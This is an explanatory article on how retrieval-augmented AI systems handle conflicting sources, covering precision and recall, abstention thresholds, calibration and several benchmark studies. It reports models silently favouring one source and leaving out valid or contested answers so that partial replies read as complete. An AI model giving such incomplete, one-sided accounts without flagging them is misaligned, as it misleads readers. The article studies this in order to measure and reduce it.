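# Precision and recall when sources conflict: when an AI system should leave an uncertain answer out

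## Background: answering from sources that disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, 2025). Developers use RAG because a language model on its own sometimes invents facts, and because its knowledge goes out of date. But the documents often support different answers to the same question, so the system can repeat a falsehood or leave out a correct answer. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

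### From question to answer

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design as having two stages. A retriever, which may be a web search engine or an index of private files, selects a small set of passages likely to contain the answer. The language model then receives the question and passages in one prompt and writes a reply.

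Between the stages, someone has to decide how much of each page to give the model. For their own test set, Cattan and colleagues took up to ten Google results per question, cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and kept the window whose numerical representation best matched that of the question. They gave the model that window along with the result's web address, title, Google snippet, and date, if available.

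No step in this sequence checks whether the passages agree. The retriever measures how well a passage matches the question, and a passage with a wrong answer can match as well as one with the right answer. When Liu and colleagues searched Google in June 2024 for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the answers in the top ten results included July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

In their test for conflict, a reader answers the question *q* from one passage *c* at a time, giving an answer *a* for each. The question has conflicting contexts if any two answers differ (*aᵢ ≠ aⱼ*). This standard is looser than logical contradiction, since two compatible passages can still lead a reader to different answers. The looser standard suits RAG, where a merely plausible answer can also mislead the model, but it raises the count of conflicts.

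### Conflict with the model's own memory

Documents can also contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this *context-memory* conflict, and they call disagreement among the retrieved documents *inter-context* conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes both terms from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. A common cause of context-memory conflict is that the world changed after training and the document records the change, as *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) explains.

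Telling a model to follow the document is sensible when a recent, reliable document contradicts the model's memory, but useless when two documents contradict each other.

In practice the two kinds of conflict mix, because a model can use its memory to choose between sources without saying so. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, gave models pairs of passages that supported different answers. Models with a prior belief about the answer were much more likely to rely on memory to choose. Claude 3 Sonnet favoured one passage without stating a reason 23.7% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38.1% of the time. Those models are now old and the rates have probably changed, but a reader still can't tell from such an answer that the sources conflicted.

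### Three causes of disagreement

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "In what year was Michael Jordan born?" to distinguish three causes of conflict between sources.

- **An ambiguous question.** One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for the professor Michael I. Jordan. Both answers are valid, and a good response states both.
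- **Misinformation.** Another document gives 1998 for the basketball player. The answer is false, and a good response leaves it out.
- **Irrelevant text.** A retrieved page may share words with the question without answering it. Cattan and colleagues asked where peaches come from and got, beside pages on the fruit's origin in China, a page praising the peaches of a farm in California. A good response ignores such text.

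The trouble is that these can look alike from inside the system. If one document supports 1956 and one supports 1998, counting documents cannot tell the overlooked professor from the error. A filter strict enough to remove the falsehood may remove the valid minority answer with it. (Wang and colleagues built a dataset, RAMDocs, that mixes all three causes, and the argument for omission leans on it.)

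Sources can also disagree because some are out of date. A Google search for how many countries recognise same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38. An outdated answer is wrong for someone asking today, so it is grouped here with misinformation, though a publication date may help to expose it. Contested questions of opinion may have no correct answer, and Cattan and colleagues want the response to set out the competing views neutrally.

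When Cattan and colleagues told models the true type of conflict, the share of responses that handled it appropriately rose by about 24 percentage points. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, used the same questions to test how well current systems identify the type themselves. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right type out of five in only 70.0% of cases. A system that relies on such a label will therefore often handle the conflict in the wrong way.

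### How common conflict is

The usual figure for how often sources conflict comes from QACC (Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts), a dataset that Liu and colleagues published in April 2025. To find out whether conflict arises even when the question is clear, they took the 1,510 questions labeled unambiguous in AmbigQA, an older dataset, and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. One crowd worker per question, who had passed a qualifying exam, read the results and recorded every answer they found. As many as 25% of the questions had conflicting contexts, and about 10% had at least three different answers. Among the questions with conflict, only 29% had an answer that at least half of the results supported, so majority voting usually could not settle the conflict.

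Answers were also worse when sources conflicted. GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer exactly on 54.1% of the questions without conflict and 42.5% of those with it.

The 25% figure best describes how often a system that reads snippets will meet differing answers, because the workers read Google's snippets rather than whole pages. Disagreement between full pages may well be rarer, since sources can seem to conflict in snippets when they don't in full. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, the snippets for a question about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Agreement on what counts as conflict was also only fair to good, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.615 on 50 questions that one of the researchers re-checked.

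Careful editing makes contradictions less common but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia, used an AI system to search for contradictions, and confirmed 23 by hand, which means that at least 3.3% of the facts conflict with another statement in Wikipedia. They also reported that 4.0% of answers in AmbigQA, the collection QACC is based on, are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. The methods differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, but the gap between 4% and QACC's 25% suggests that most of the conflict QACC measured comes from the open web or the snippet format.

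In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a deployed search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had already passed an automatic check for correctness. At least 53 of them (21%) relied on conflicting sources, and 32 of those did not acknowledge the conflict. The true share could be higher, because the audit stopped at the first fault it found in each answer, and 112 answers failed on their citations before they were checked for conflict.

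Outright misinformation seems to cause only a small share of conflicts between sources. Cattan and colleagues chose 458 questions from collections known to produce conflict, and their expert annotators attributed only 5 to misinformation, compared with 62 to outdated pages. These are not natural rates because the researchers selected the questions, but 5 is still very few for a set chosen this way. The researchers suspect that search engines already rank misleading pages lower. Most experiments on misinformation plant the falsehoods themselves, so they can measure how a system responds to a falsehood but not how often it will encounter one.

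### Counting errors when several answers are valid

Precision and recall put numbers on the two errors. For a question with several valid answers, a *true positive* is a valid answer that the system states, a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it states, and a *false negative* is a valid answer that it fails to state. Then:

- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of stated answers that are correct;
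- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of valid answers that the system states.

The Michael Jordan question has two valid answers, 1963 and 1956. A system that replies "1963 or 1998" has one true positive (1963), one false positive (1998) and one false negative (1956), so its precision and recall are both 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Other replies to the same question score as follows.

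| Answers stated | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, 1998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1963, 1956, 1998 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1963 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 | undefined | 0% |

The second and third rows show the trade-off. If 1956 and 1998 have one supporting document each, a rule that accepts any supported answer produces the second row, and a rule that requires two documents produces the third. Which is better depends on how much harm a false date does compared with a missing one, which precision and recall don't measure. The last row matters for scoring because a system that states nothing has undefined precision, since the formula divides zero by zero.

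### Omission, abstention and hedging

*Omission* means leaving an uncertain answer or claim out of a response that still includes others, as in the third row of the table. *Abstention* means giving no answer to the question, for example by replying "I don't know". *Hedging* means stating an answer while marking it as uncertain or disputed.

The meaning of "abstention" varies. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and presenting conflicting conclusions. A narrower sense, in which abstaining means withholding a claim, is more useful for counting errors because a hedged claim still reaches the reader.

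Hedging sometimes avoids the trade-off. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the search engine Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It answered with an unqualified yes, although some of the documents it retrieved described exceptions such as severe allergies. A sentence on those exceptions would have made the answer more accurate without making it much longer. But hedging can also leave the reader to work out which claim is right, which is the system's job. Asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the correct premiere date, 4 April 2017, and then added a wrong release date from another page. Cattan and colleagues marked the response as a failure, and they found that models frequently hedge even when the sources do not conflict.

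### Measures for a system that may stay silent

A system that can abstain needs measures that account for the questions it leaves unanswered. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. *Selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those questions, and *selective risk* is one minus selective accuracy. If a system answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 72 right, its coverage is 80%, its selective accuracy is 72 ÷ 80 = 90%, and its selective risk is 10%.

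Now suppose the system becomes more cautious, answers 50 questions and gets 48 right. Selective accuracy rises to 96%, but 24 people who would have received a correct answer now receive none. Wen and colleagues measure this *over-abstention* separately, as the share of answerable questions on which the system abstains. Coverage also doesn't measure omissions within an answer. If a system gives only the basketball player's birth year and leaves out the professor, its recall falls but its coverage does not, because it has still answered the question.

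Most systems withhold any answer whose *confidence score* falls below a *threshold*. The score is meant to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, or to estimate that likelihood, and it can do one well and the other badly.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. A system that gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.8 is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident by 0.2 if six are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Khatri and colleagues measured this error for 11 models that classify the type of conflict and found values from 0.031 to 0.188. Seven of the models were overconfident on average.

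*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

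Halving all four scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because their order stays the same, but changes the calibration substantially. This doesn't matter to someone who sets a threshold by trial on past questions, since only the order of the scores matters there. But someone who derives the threshold from an error penalty, as a minimum probability of being right, needs scores that match the actual probability of being right.

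## The argument that a repeated falsehood is worse than a missing answer

The argument for leaving uncertain answers out comes from a short passage in which Wang and colleagues interpret one of their experiments. Over several rounds of processing, their system became slightly more precise and slightly less complete, which they considered a good trade-off. They argue that when sources conflict, repeating misinformation "could be more harmful" than missing a correct answer. A model may therefore do better to omit an answer it is unsure of.

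Someone who reads a false date usually can't tell from the answer that it is false, and may act on it or pass it on. If the answer leaves the date out, the reader knows as much as before and can look elsewhere.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The omitted answer has to be reasonably likely to be false, because otherwise caution mostly throws away good answers. And the omission has to leave the reader no worse off, which isn't so if the reader mistakes a partial answer for a complete one. (Even if both hold, the right amount of caution depends on how much worse a falsehood is, and the cost rule in the next section makes that exact.)

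### RAMDocs: falsehoods among several valid answers

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs to test whether a system can keep several valid answers while rejecting false ones. They started from AmbigDocs, an older set of questions about different people, places or things that share a name, and assembled a pool of documents for each of 500 questions.

1. They sampled between one and three of the question's valid answers.
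2. For each of those answers, they searched the web, cut the pages into passages of up to 100 words, and kept one to three passages that contained the answer.
3. They added up to two misinformation documents. To make one, they took another retrieved passage and replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
4. They added up to two noise documents, which were irrelevant or of low quality.

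The average question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 contain misinformation and 1.08 are noise. The support is deliberately uneven. One valid answer may have three documents and another only one, so a system that chooses answers by the number of supporting documents will tend to drop the second.

In RAMDocs, about 86% of the documents that support an answer support a valid one (3.84 out of 4.45 per question, on average). Because there are only 0.61 misinformation documents per question on average, at least 39% of the questions must have none. So a system that omits answers without a good way of telling which are false will mostly omit valid ones, even in this dataset, where the researchers planted the falsehoods.

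### MADAM-RAG: one agent per document

Wang and colleagues propose a method called MADAM-RAG (Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG). Its "agents" are separate calls to the same language model.

1. Each agent receives the question and a single document, and writes an answer with an explanation. It sees no other document, so three pages that repeat one answer cannot crowd out a fourth page that gives another.
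2. An aggregator, which is one more call to the model, reads all the agents' responses and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. In the next round, each agent receives the joint answer and explanation along with its own document, and either keeps or changes its answer. The aggregator then writes a new joint answer.
4. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds at most. The user gets the last joint answer.

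For the question about Michael Jordan's birth year, the agents might start with 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". Ideally the aggregator keeps the first two and drops 1998. For a question with an average number of documents, three full rounds take about 20 model calls, compared with one for a plain prompt.

The aggregator's instructions are to provide all possible correct answers and to reply "unknown" if there are none. They contain nothing about a wrong answer being worse than a missing one, so the system's caution depends on the model's judgement, and the procedure has no setting that lets a developer adjust it.

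The basis for that judgement is also unclear. The worked example in the instructions, the Michael Jordan question, rejects 1998 because another agent gives 1963. The same reasoning would justify rejecting 1963. The fourth document provides a better reason, since it mentions that Jordan won a college championship in 1982, which rules out a birth in 1998. But the worked example dismisses that document as useless. In practice the model probably relies on information about Jordan from its training data, which won't help with people who don't appear there.

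### What the experiments found

The main score is *exact match*, which counts a response as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false answers that the misinformation documents support. Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with a plain prompt that contains all the documents and asks for all correct answers. They used RAMDocs and two simpler datasets, AmbigDocs and part of FaithEval. Questions in AmbigDocs have several valid answers and no planted falsehoods. In the FaithEval part, each question has one correct answer and some documents contain a planted falsehood.

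| Exact match (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, plain prompt | 27.30 | 38.50 | 21.00 |
| FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | 43.10 | 57.70 | 38.50 |
| AmbigDocs, plain prompt | 54.20 | 41.20 | 51.50 |
| AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | 58.20 | 52.70 | 63.00 |
| RAMDocs, plain prompt | 32.60 | 20.60 | 25.00 |
| RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | 34.40 | 26.40 | 28.00 |

The gains are largest on FaithEval, where no question has a second valid answer that the system could wrongly leave out. They are smallest on RAMDocs, where the system has to keep every valid answer while leaving out false ones. With Llama 3.3 70B, the number of correct responses on RAMDocs rises from 163 to 172 out of 500, a difference that could be due to chance.

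Some of these results do show how damaging misinformation can be. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.00% on FaithEval with no documents and 21.00% with documents that contained planted falsehoods.

Removing conflicting material can also remove correct answers. Astute RAG sorts the retrieved passages and the model's internal knowledge into consistent groups and answers from the most reliable group. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the FaithEval score from 21.00% to 34.00%. On AmbigDocs, where several groups can be right, it scored 15.00%, compared with 51.50% for the plain prompt.

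Wang and colleagues then measured precision and recall separately, using Llama 3.3 70B. With the aggregator, precision on RAMDocs rose from 67.41% after one round to 68.52% after two and 68.57% after three, while recall fell slightly. This result led them to argue for caution.

They also tested the effect of increasing misinformation on 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document. They added one, two and then three documents that all gave the same false answer. The scores for the plain prompt and Astute RAG each dropped by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also dropped but stayed the highest at every level of misinformation.

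A companion test contained no misinformation. One valid answer always had a single supporting document, while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. Scores with the plain prompt fell by up to 8%, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to models favouring the answer with more support and suppressing the other. Adding true, relevant documents therefore made the responses worse. MADAM-RAG reduced the drop, which is a good reason to use one agent per document, but the improvement is in recall and has nothing to do with caution.

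### How well the results support the argument

The experiments did not measure harm. No one read the responses and then made a decision, so the claim that a falsehood does more damage than a missing answer is an assumption Wang and colleagues made. It may well be right for some questions. Testing it would require comparing what readers believe or do after a false answer with what they believe or do after an incomplete one.

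The increase in precision is also small, at 1.16 points over three rounds, nearly all of it between the first and the second. After the third round, about 31% of the stated answers were still wrong. The aggregator made a bigger difference. In the first round, it raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to 68.63, from 59.79 when the agents' answers were joined together. But F1 gives wrong and missing answers equal weight, so the gain shows that the aggregator improved the responses overall, not that it gave up recall to gain precision.

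Exact match has the same limitation. It gives zero both to "1963", which leaves out the professor, and to "1963, 1956 or 1998", which includes the falsehood. A system that omits uncertain answers fails every question where an omitted answer is valid, just as it would if it had repeated misinformation. The 46% drop therefore does not show how many of the new failures came from repeating falsehoods and how many from omitting valid answers the model used to give.

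More recent work suggests that missing answers may be the bigger problem on RAMDocs. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five open models on this dataset with up to five documents in the prompt, and accuracy was only 14% to 23%. When they instructed the smaller Mistral-7B to give every supported answer, its accuracy rose by one to three points. Since a response still fails if it contains a listed falsehood, the instruction must have corrected more responses than it caused to fail. They tried this with only one model, and a stronger one might already list everything it finds.

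Lee and colleagues also noticed that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 pools. This gives a system that relies on the first document an advantage it would not have on the open web. The advantage is modest, since shuffling the documents lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points.

Their main question was whether extra model calls to judge documents are worthwhile. Scoring each document once for relevance and keeping the best ones improved accuracy on RAMDocs and on the questions from Cattan and colleagues. Further judgements, including one that favoured recent claims and claims with majority support, brought no reliable improvement. The researchers did not test MADAM-RAG. Some of its benefit may come just from reading the documents one at a time. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *To Isolate or to Score?*, found that weaker models improved greatly when they answered from each document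 separately, even without judging or debate.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the trade-off. It adapts RAMDocs into 300 questions with Chinese and English documents and tests a pipeline that, like MADAM-RAG, extracts an answer from each document separately. Fixed rules then group the answers. The system states the answer if there is one group, lists the answers as conflicting if there are several, and abstains if there are none.

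The pipeline got 97% of the questions right when the documents followed a fixed template, but this means little because a simple pattern-matching program got all of them right. Kang and colleagues then removed giveaway phrases such as "the answer is" and retested 100 questions. The pipeline gave unsupported answers, meaning answers that matched none in the documents, to 5% of the questions, compared with 19% for a plain prompt. But it got only 30% right, compared with 65% for the plain prompt. It therefore avoided 14 unsupported answers and lost 35 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer is at least 2.5 times as bad as losing a correct one.

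The experiment used one small model, and it did not count a planted falsehood as unsupported, because a document supported it. When the researchers supplied the correct extractions, the rest of the pipeline made no errors. The losses therefore came from failing to find answers in the text rather than from weighing answers and withholding them, although both look like caution to a user.

### Different conflicts call for different responses

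Misinformation is only one reason sources disagree, and omitting the answer is a poor response to some of the others. Cattan and colleagues sorted a set of 458 search questions, which they call CONFLICTS, into five types and defined a proper response for each type. Two experts labelled every question independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Questions | Example | Proper response |
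|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
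| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, and mention older ones only if useful |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

Complementary information differs from conflicting opinions in that one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once. Public transport can be faster in one city and slower in another, so both claims can be true. But fasting can't be both advisable and inadvisable for the same patient.

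The proper response leaves out a competing answer only when the conflict comes from outdated information or misinformation, which accounts for 67 questions (15%). For 230 questions (50%), the proper response states more than one answer or view. These proportions don't reflect how often such conflicts occur naturally, but they still count against omission as a general policy for conflicting sources.

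In newer benchmarks, the right response also depends on the case. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflict question by whether a responsible reply should answer, explain the disagreement or abstain. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gives separate scores for identifying the type of conflict and for the answer, so a model that identifies a dispute but omits it from its answer gets credit only for identifying it.

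### One-sided answers to contested questions

Cattan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether responses followed the expected behaviour. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. In the second column, the model first predicted the type of conflict, and in the third, the researchers told it the true type.

| Expected behaviour (%) | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | True type given |
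|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Under the plain prompt, the model handled barely a third of the contested questions properly. When the researchers read a sample of failures, they found that responses to these questions gave only one viewpoint, or gave several but strongly favoured one. Yet across all the questions, the sources supported 96.2% of the model's factual sentences. A response can leave out one side of a dispute without making any unsupported claims, so designing a system only to avoid false statements would not prevent this.

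Predicting the type of conflict more than doubled the score on contested questions but lowered it by a few points on questions without conflict. Scores improved least on questions involving outdated information or misinformation. Even with the information that some source was outdated or wrong, the model mishandled about one in five of these questions, perhaps because that didn't identify the source.

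The figure of 36.2% may be too pessimistic. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as expected on 82.4% of contested questions under the same plain prompt. However, they turned reasoning off, and Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Their judge was also more lenient across all types, passing 87.9% of the plain-prompt responses, while the original judge had passed 65.7% for the same model without reasoning. The true failure rate is therefore hard to determine. Knowing the type helped in both studies, and in the repeat it raised the score on contested questions to 97.1%.

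Neither judge saw the retrieved documents. A judge without them can tell that a response sounds one-sided, but may well miss a viewpoint that was in the sources but not in the response. So even the higher of the two scores may not reflect every omission.

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a falsehood, as selective omission requires. They took 96 questions whose sources agreed and, for each, rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered cases as misinformation and wrongly gave the same label to 3.1% of the originals. It reported a difference between the sources in 71.9% of the altered cases, so it often noticed the disagreement but attributed it to something other than misinformation. If it treated the false answer as another valid view, it would repeat the falsehood.

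### Precise answers that leave things out

In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) measured omission directly, using naturally occurring disagreements. Their dataset, NatConfQA, draws on two fact-checking collections, one about the climate and one about health, in which some claims have both supporting and refuting evidence. Annotators turned such claims into questions, listed the answers the passages gave, and marked which pairs conflict. One question asks how much warming greenhouse gases cause, and the passages give both 0.45°C and 0.8°C. The dataset has 269 questions with conflict and 408 without, averaging 5.6 passages each.

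The researchers tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ordinary prompt. On the questions with conflict, precision was between 92% and 98% and recall was between 56% and 71%. In other words, the models rarely added anything that wasn't in the passages, but they left out between 29% and 44% of the answers they should have given. On the questions without conflict, the four models that the researchers tested had F1 scores above 90, so they could find several answers well enough when the answers agreed. (All eight models are now old, and current ones may omit less.)

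"Precision" here counts any answer that appears in the passages as correct, even if it is false, so a model would lose no precision by repeating a falsehood from a passage. The 92% to 98% precision therefore doesn't show that models avoid misinformation. It also isn't comparable with the 67% to 69% for MADAM-RAG, which counts only valid answers as correct.

Nachshoni and colleagues then checked 160 responses by hand and found errors in half of them. The most common error, at 42%, was choosing one answer and ignoring the others. In 17% of cases the model merged the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging two numbers, which can produce a figure that no source gave. In 13% it invented information to reconcile the sources, and in 5% it did not answer. The model therefore left out conflicting answers without saying so more often than it declined to answer, and a reader would have taken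 the response for a complete answer.

After a simple instruction to look for conflicts and point them out, the models reported between 7.5 and 27.6 percentage points more of them. For six of the eight, recall of answers also rose, by up to 7.3 points, while precision changed by no more than 2.2 points in either direction. On these questions, the models had been leaving out answers without gaining much precision.

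The instruction lowered F1 by up to 5.5 points on questions without conflict. It also helped less on questions that mixed conflicting and compatible answers, where the average share of conflicts reported rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 54.5% to 71.3% on yes/no questions. Mixed questions resemble the Michael Jordan example, in which two dates are compatible and a third is not, and they are also where it is hardest to choose between stating an answer and omitting it.

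### How leaving out an answer misleads

Suppose someone wants the birth year of Michael I. Jordan, the professor, but asks only when Michael Jordan was born. The system finds both the professor and the basketball player, leaves out the professor because his birth year is uncertain, and returns "1963", the player's birth year. By the usual count, the response has perfect precision and one false negative. But the reader now believes that the professor was born in 1963. The omission caused the same kind of false belief as a false positive would, so in this case it is wrong to assume that a missing answer leaves the reader no worse off.

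The reply did damage because it didn't specify what it covered. "I don't know" would have led the reader to look elsewhere. So would "1963, for the basketball player", which leaves out the professor but makes the omission visible. In one of the examples from Cattan and colleagues, a model answered a question about who has the biggest airport by naming King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, the largest by land area, and did not mention that Atlanta's is the busiest. They marked this as a failure, which is fair, but the response specified that it was comparing land area, so a reader who cared about passengers could notice the gap.

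An answer to a disputed question may omit the part that matters most. The sources on fasting and diabetes include a report of small studies in which fasting reduced patients' weight and their need for insulin, and a page that advises people with diabetes against fasting. A response that gives only the studies can be accurate in every sentence and still lead a patient to start fasting without knowing about the warning. Leaving out the studies would probably do less harm, since the patient would only miss a possible treatment. The harm from each omission depends on what the missing information would have led the patient to do.

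Minority answers are especially likely to be dropped, because models tend to favor the answer that more documents support, as the test with uneven support showed. The number of documents partly reflects how much people have written about a subject. The basketball player has more pages than the professor, and an old finding usually has more than a new one that corrects it. A rule that drops poorly documented answers will therefore repeatedly leave out correct answers about lesser-known people and recent corrections. Khatri and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately use an automatic conflict detector to suppress minority viewpoints. Some minority answers are errors, however, like the wrong release date for *Prison Break*.

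Many common measures of accuracy miss hidden disputes because they accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even if others contradict it. In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues check each claim against every document separately and count the claims that some documents support and others contradict. A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by both, so a hedged response gets a better score. On 100 contested questions, about 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's responses were supported by at least one source and contradicted by another. Two prompts that asked for more balance reduced this only to about 50%.

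That is a much weaker effect than Nachshoni and colleagues got from their instruction, and the measures may explain part of the difference. *ConflictScore* splits a response into small claims before checking them. If a response describes one side of a dispute in one sentence and the other side in the next, each sentence can still count as contradicted, even though the reader has seen both sides.

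## The cost rule for answering or staying silent

A developer who can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, and how much worse a wrong answer is than none, can use a short calculation to decide whether the system should give it.

### One answer or none

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

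p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0, so the system should answer only when this amount is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

With L = 3, for example, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the system should give it. An answer that is 60% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the system should stay silent.

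| Error penalty L | Answer only above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, score language models with these four penalties. A penalty of 0 is the ordinary accuracy score, under which guessing never scores lower than abstaining. They also note that a penalty has the same effect as a reward for abstaining. If a wrong answer earns 0 and abstention earns 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

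The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derives the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In Chow's version, as restated in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), an error costs 1, a rejection costs less, and the system rejects when its chance of error exceeds the cost of rejection. The points above fit this version because, compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so a rejection costs 1 ÷ (1 + L) times as much as an error. Rejecting when the chance of error, 1 − p, exceeds that cost gives the same threshold as before.

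So far silence has cost nothing. If abstaining loses a points, the system should answer when p − (1 − p)L is greater than −a, which lowers the threshold to

p > (L − a) ÷ (1 + L).

With L = 3 and a = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. If silence is as bad as an error (a = L), the threshold is zero and the system should always give its best guess. The penalty a can also be negative. If an "I don't know" sends the reader to a pharmacist who knows the answer, silence has some value, and a = −0.5 raises the threshold to 87.5%.

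*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the loss from choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining when abstaining carries no penalty. The loss is (1 + L) times the distance between p and the threshold. At L = 3, answering at 70% instead of abstaining loses only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points, so close calls hardly matter. At L = 99, a wrong choice at the same distance of five percentage points loses 5 points, as much as five correct answers earn.

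### Several candidate answers

When a question may have several valid answers, the system can decide on each one separately. Let each valid answer it states be worth b and each falsehood cost c, while an answer it leaves out counts for nothing. Adding a candidate with probability p changes the expected value of the response by pb − (1 − p)c. The system should therefore include the candidate when

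p > c ÷ (b + c).

When b = 1, this is the earlier rule with L replaced by c. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general form of this threshold for any decision between two options.

Suppose a system is asked when Michael Jordan was born and gives 1963 a probability of 0.9, 1956 a probability of 0.6 and 1998 a probability of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because more than one answer can be valid. Their sum, 1.8, is the expected number of valid answers among the three. With b = 1, the options compare as follows.

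| Answers stated | Expected valid | Expected false | Precision | Recall | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 ÷ 1.8 = 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1963 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 ÷ 1 = 90% | 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 50% | 0.8 | **0.6** |
| 1963, 1956 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 ÷ 2 = 75% | 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 83% | **1.0** | 0 |
| 1963, 1956, 1998 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 ÷ 3 = 60% | 1.8 ÷ 1.8 = 100% | 0.6 | −1.8 |

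If the penalty for a falsehood equals the reward for a valid answer, the threshold is 50% and the best response states two answers. Tripling the penalty raises the threshold to 75%, and the best response then states only one. This lowers recall by 33 percentage points and raises precision by 15, which is a worthwhile trade at the higher penalty.

Precision and recall here are ratios of expected counts, the values they would approach if we pooled the counts from many such questions. Recall covers only the three candidates, so if the search missed a valid answer, actual recall would be lower.

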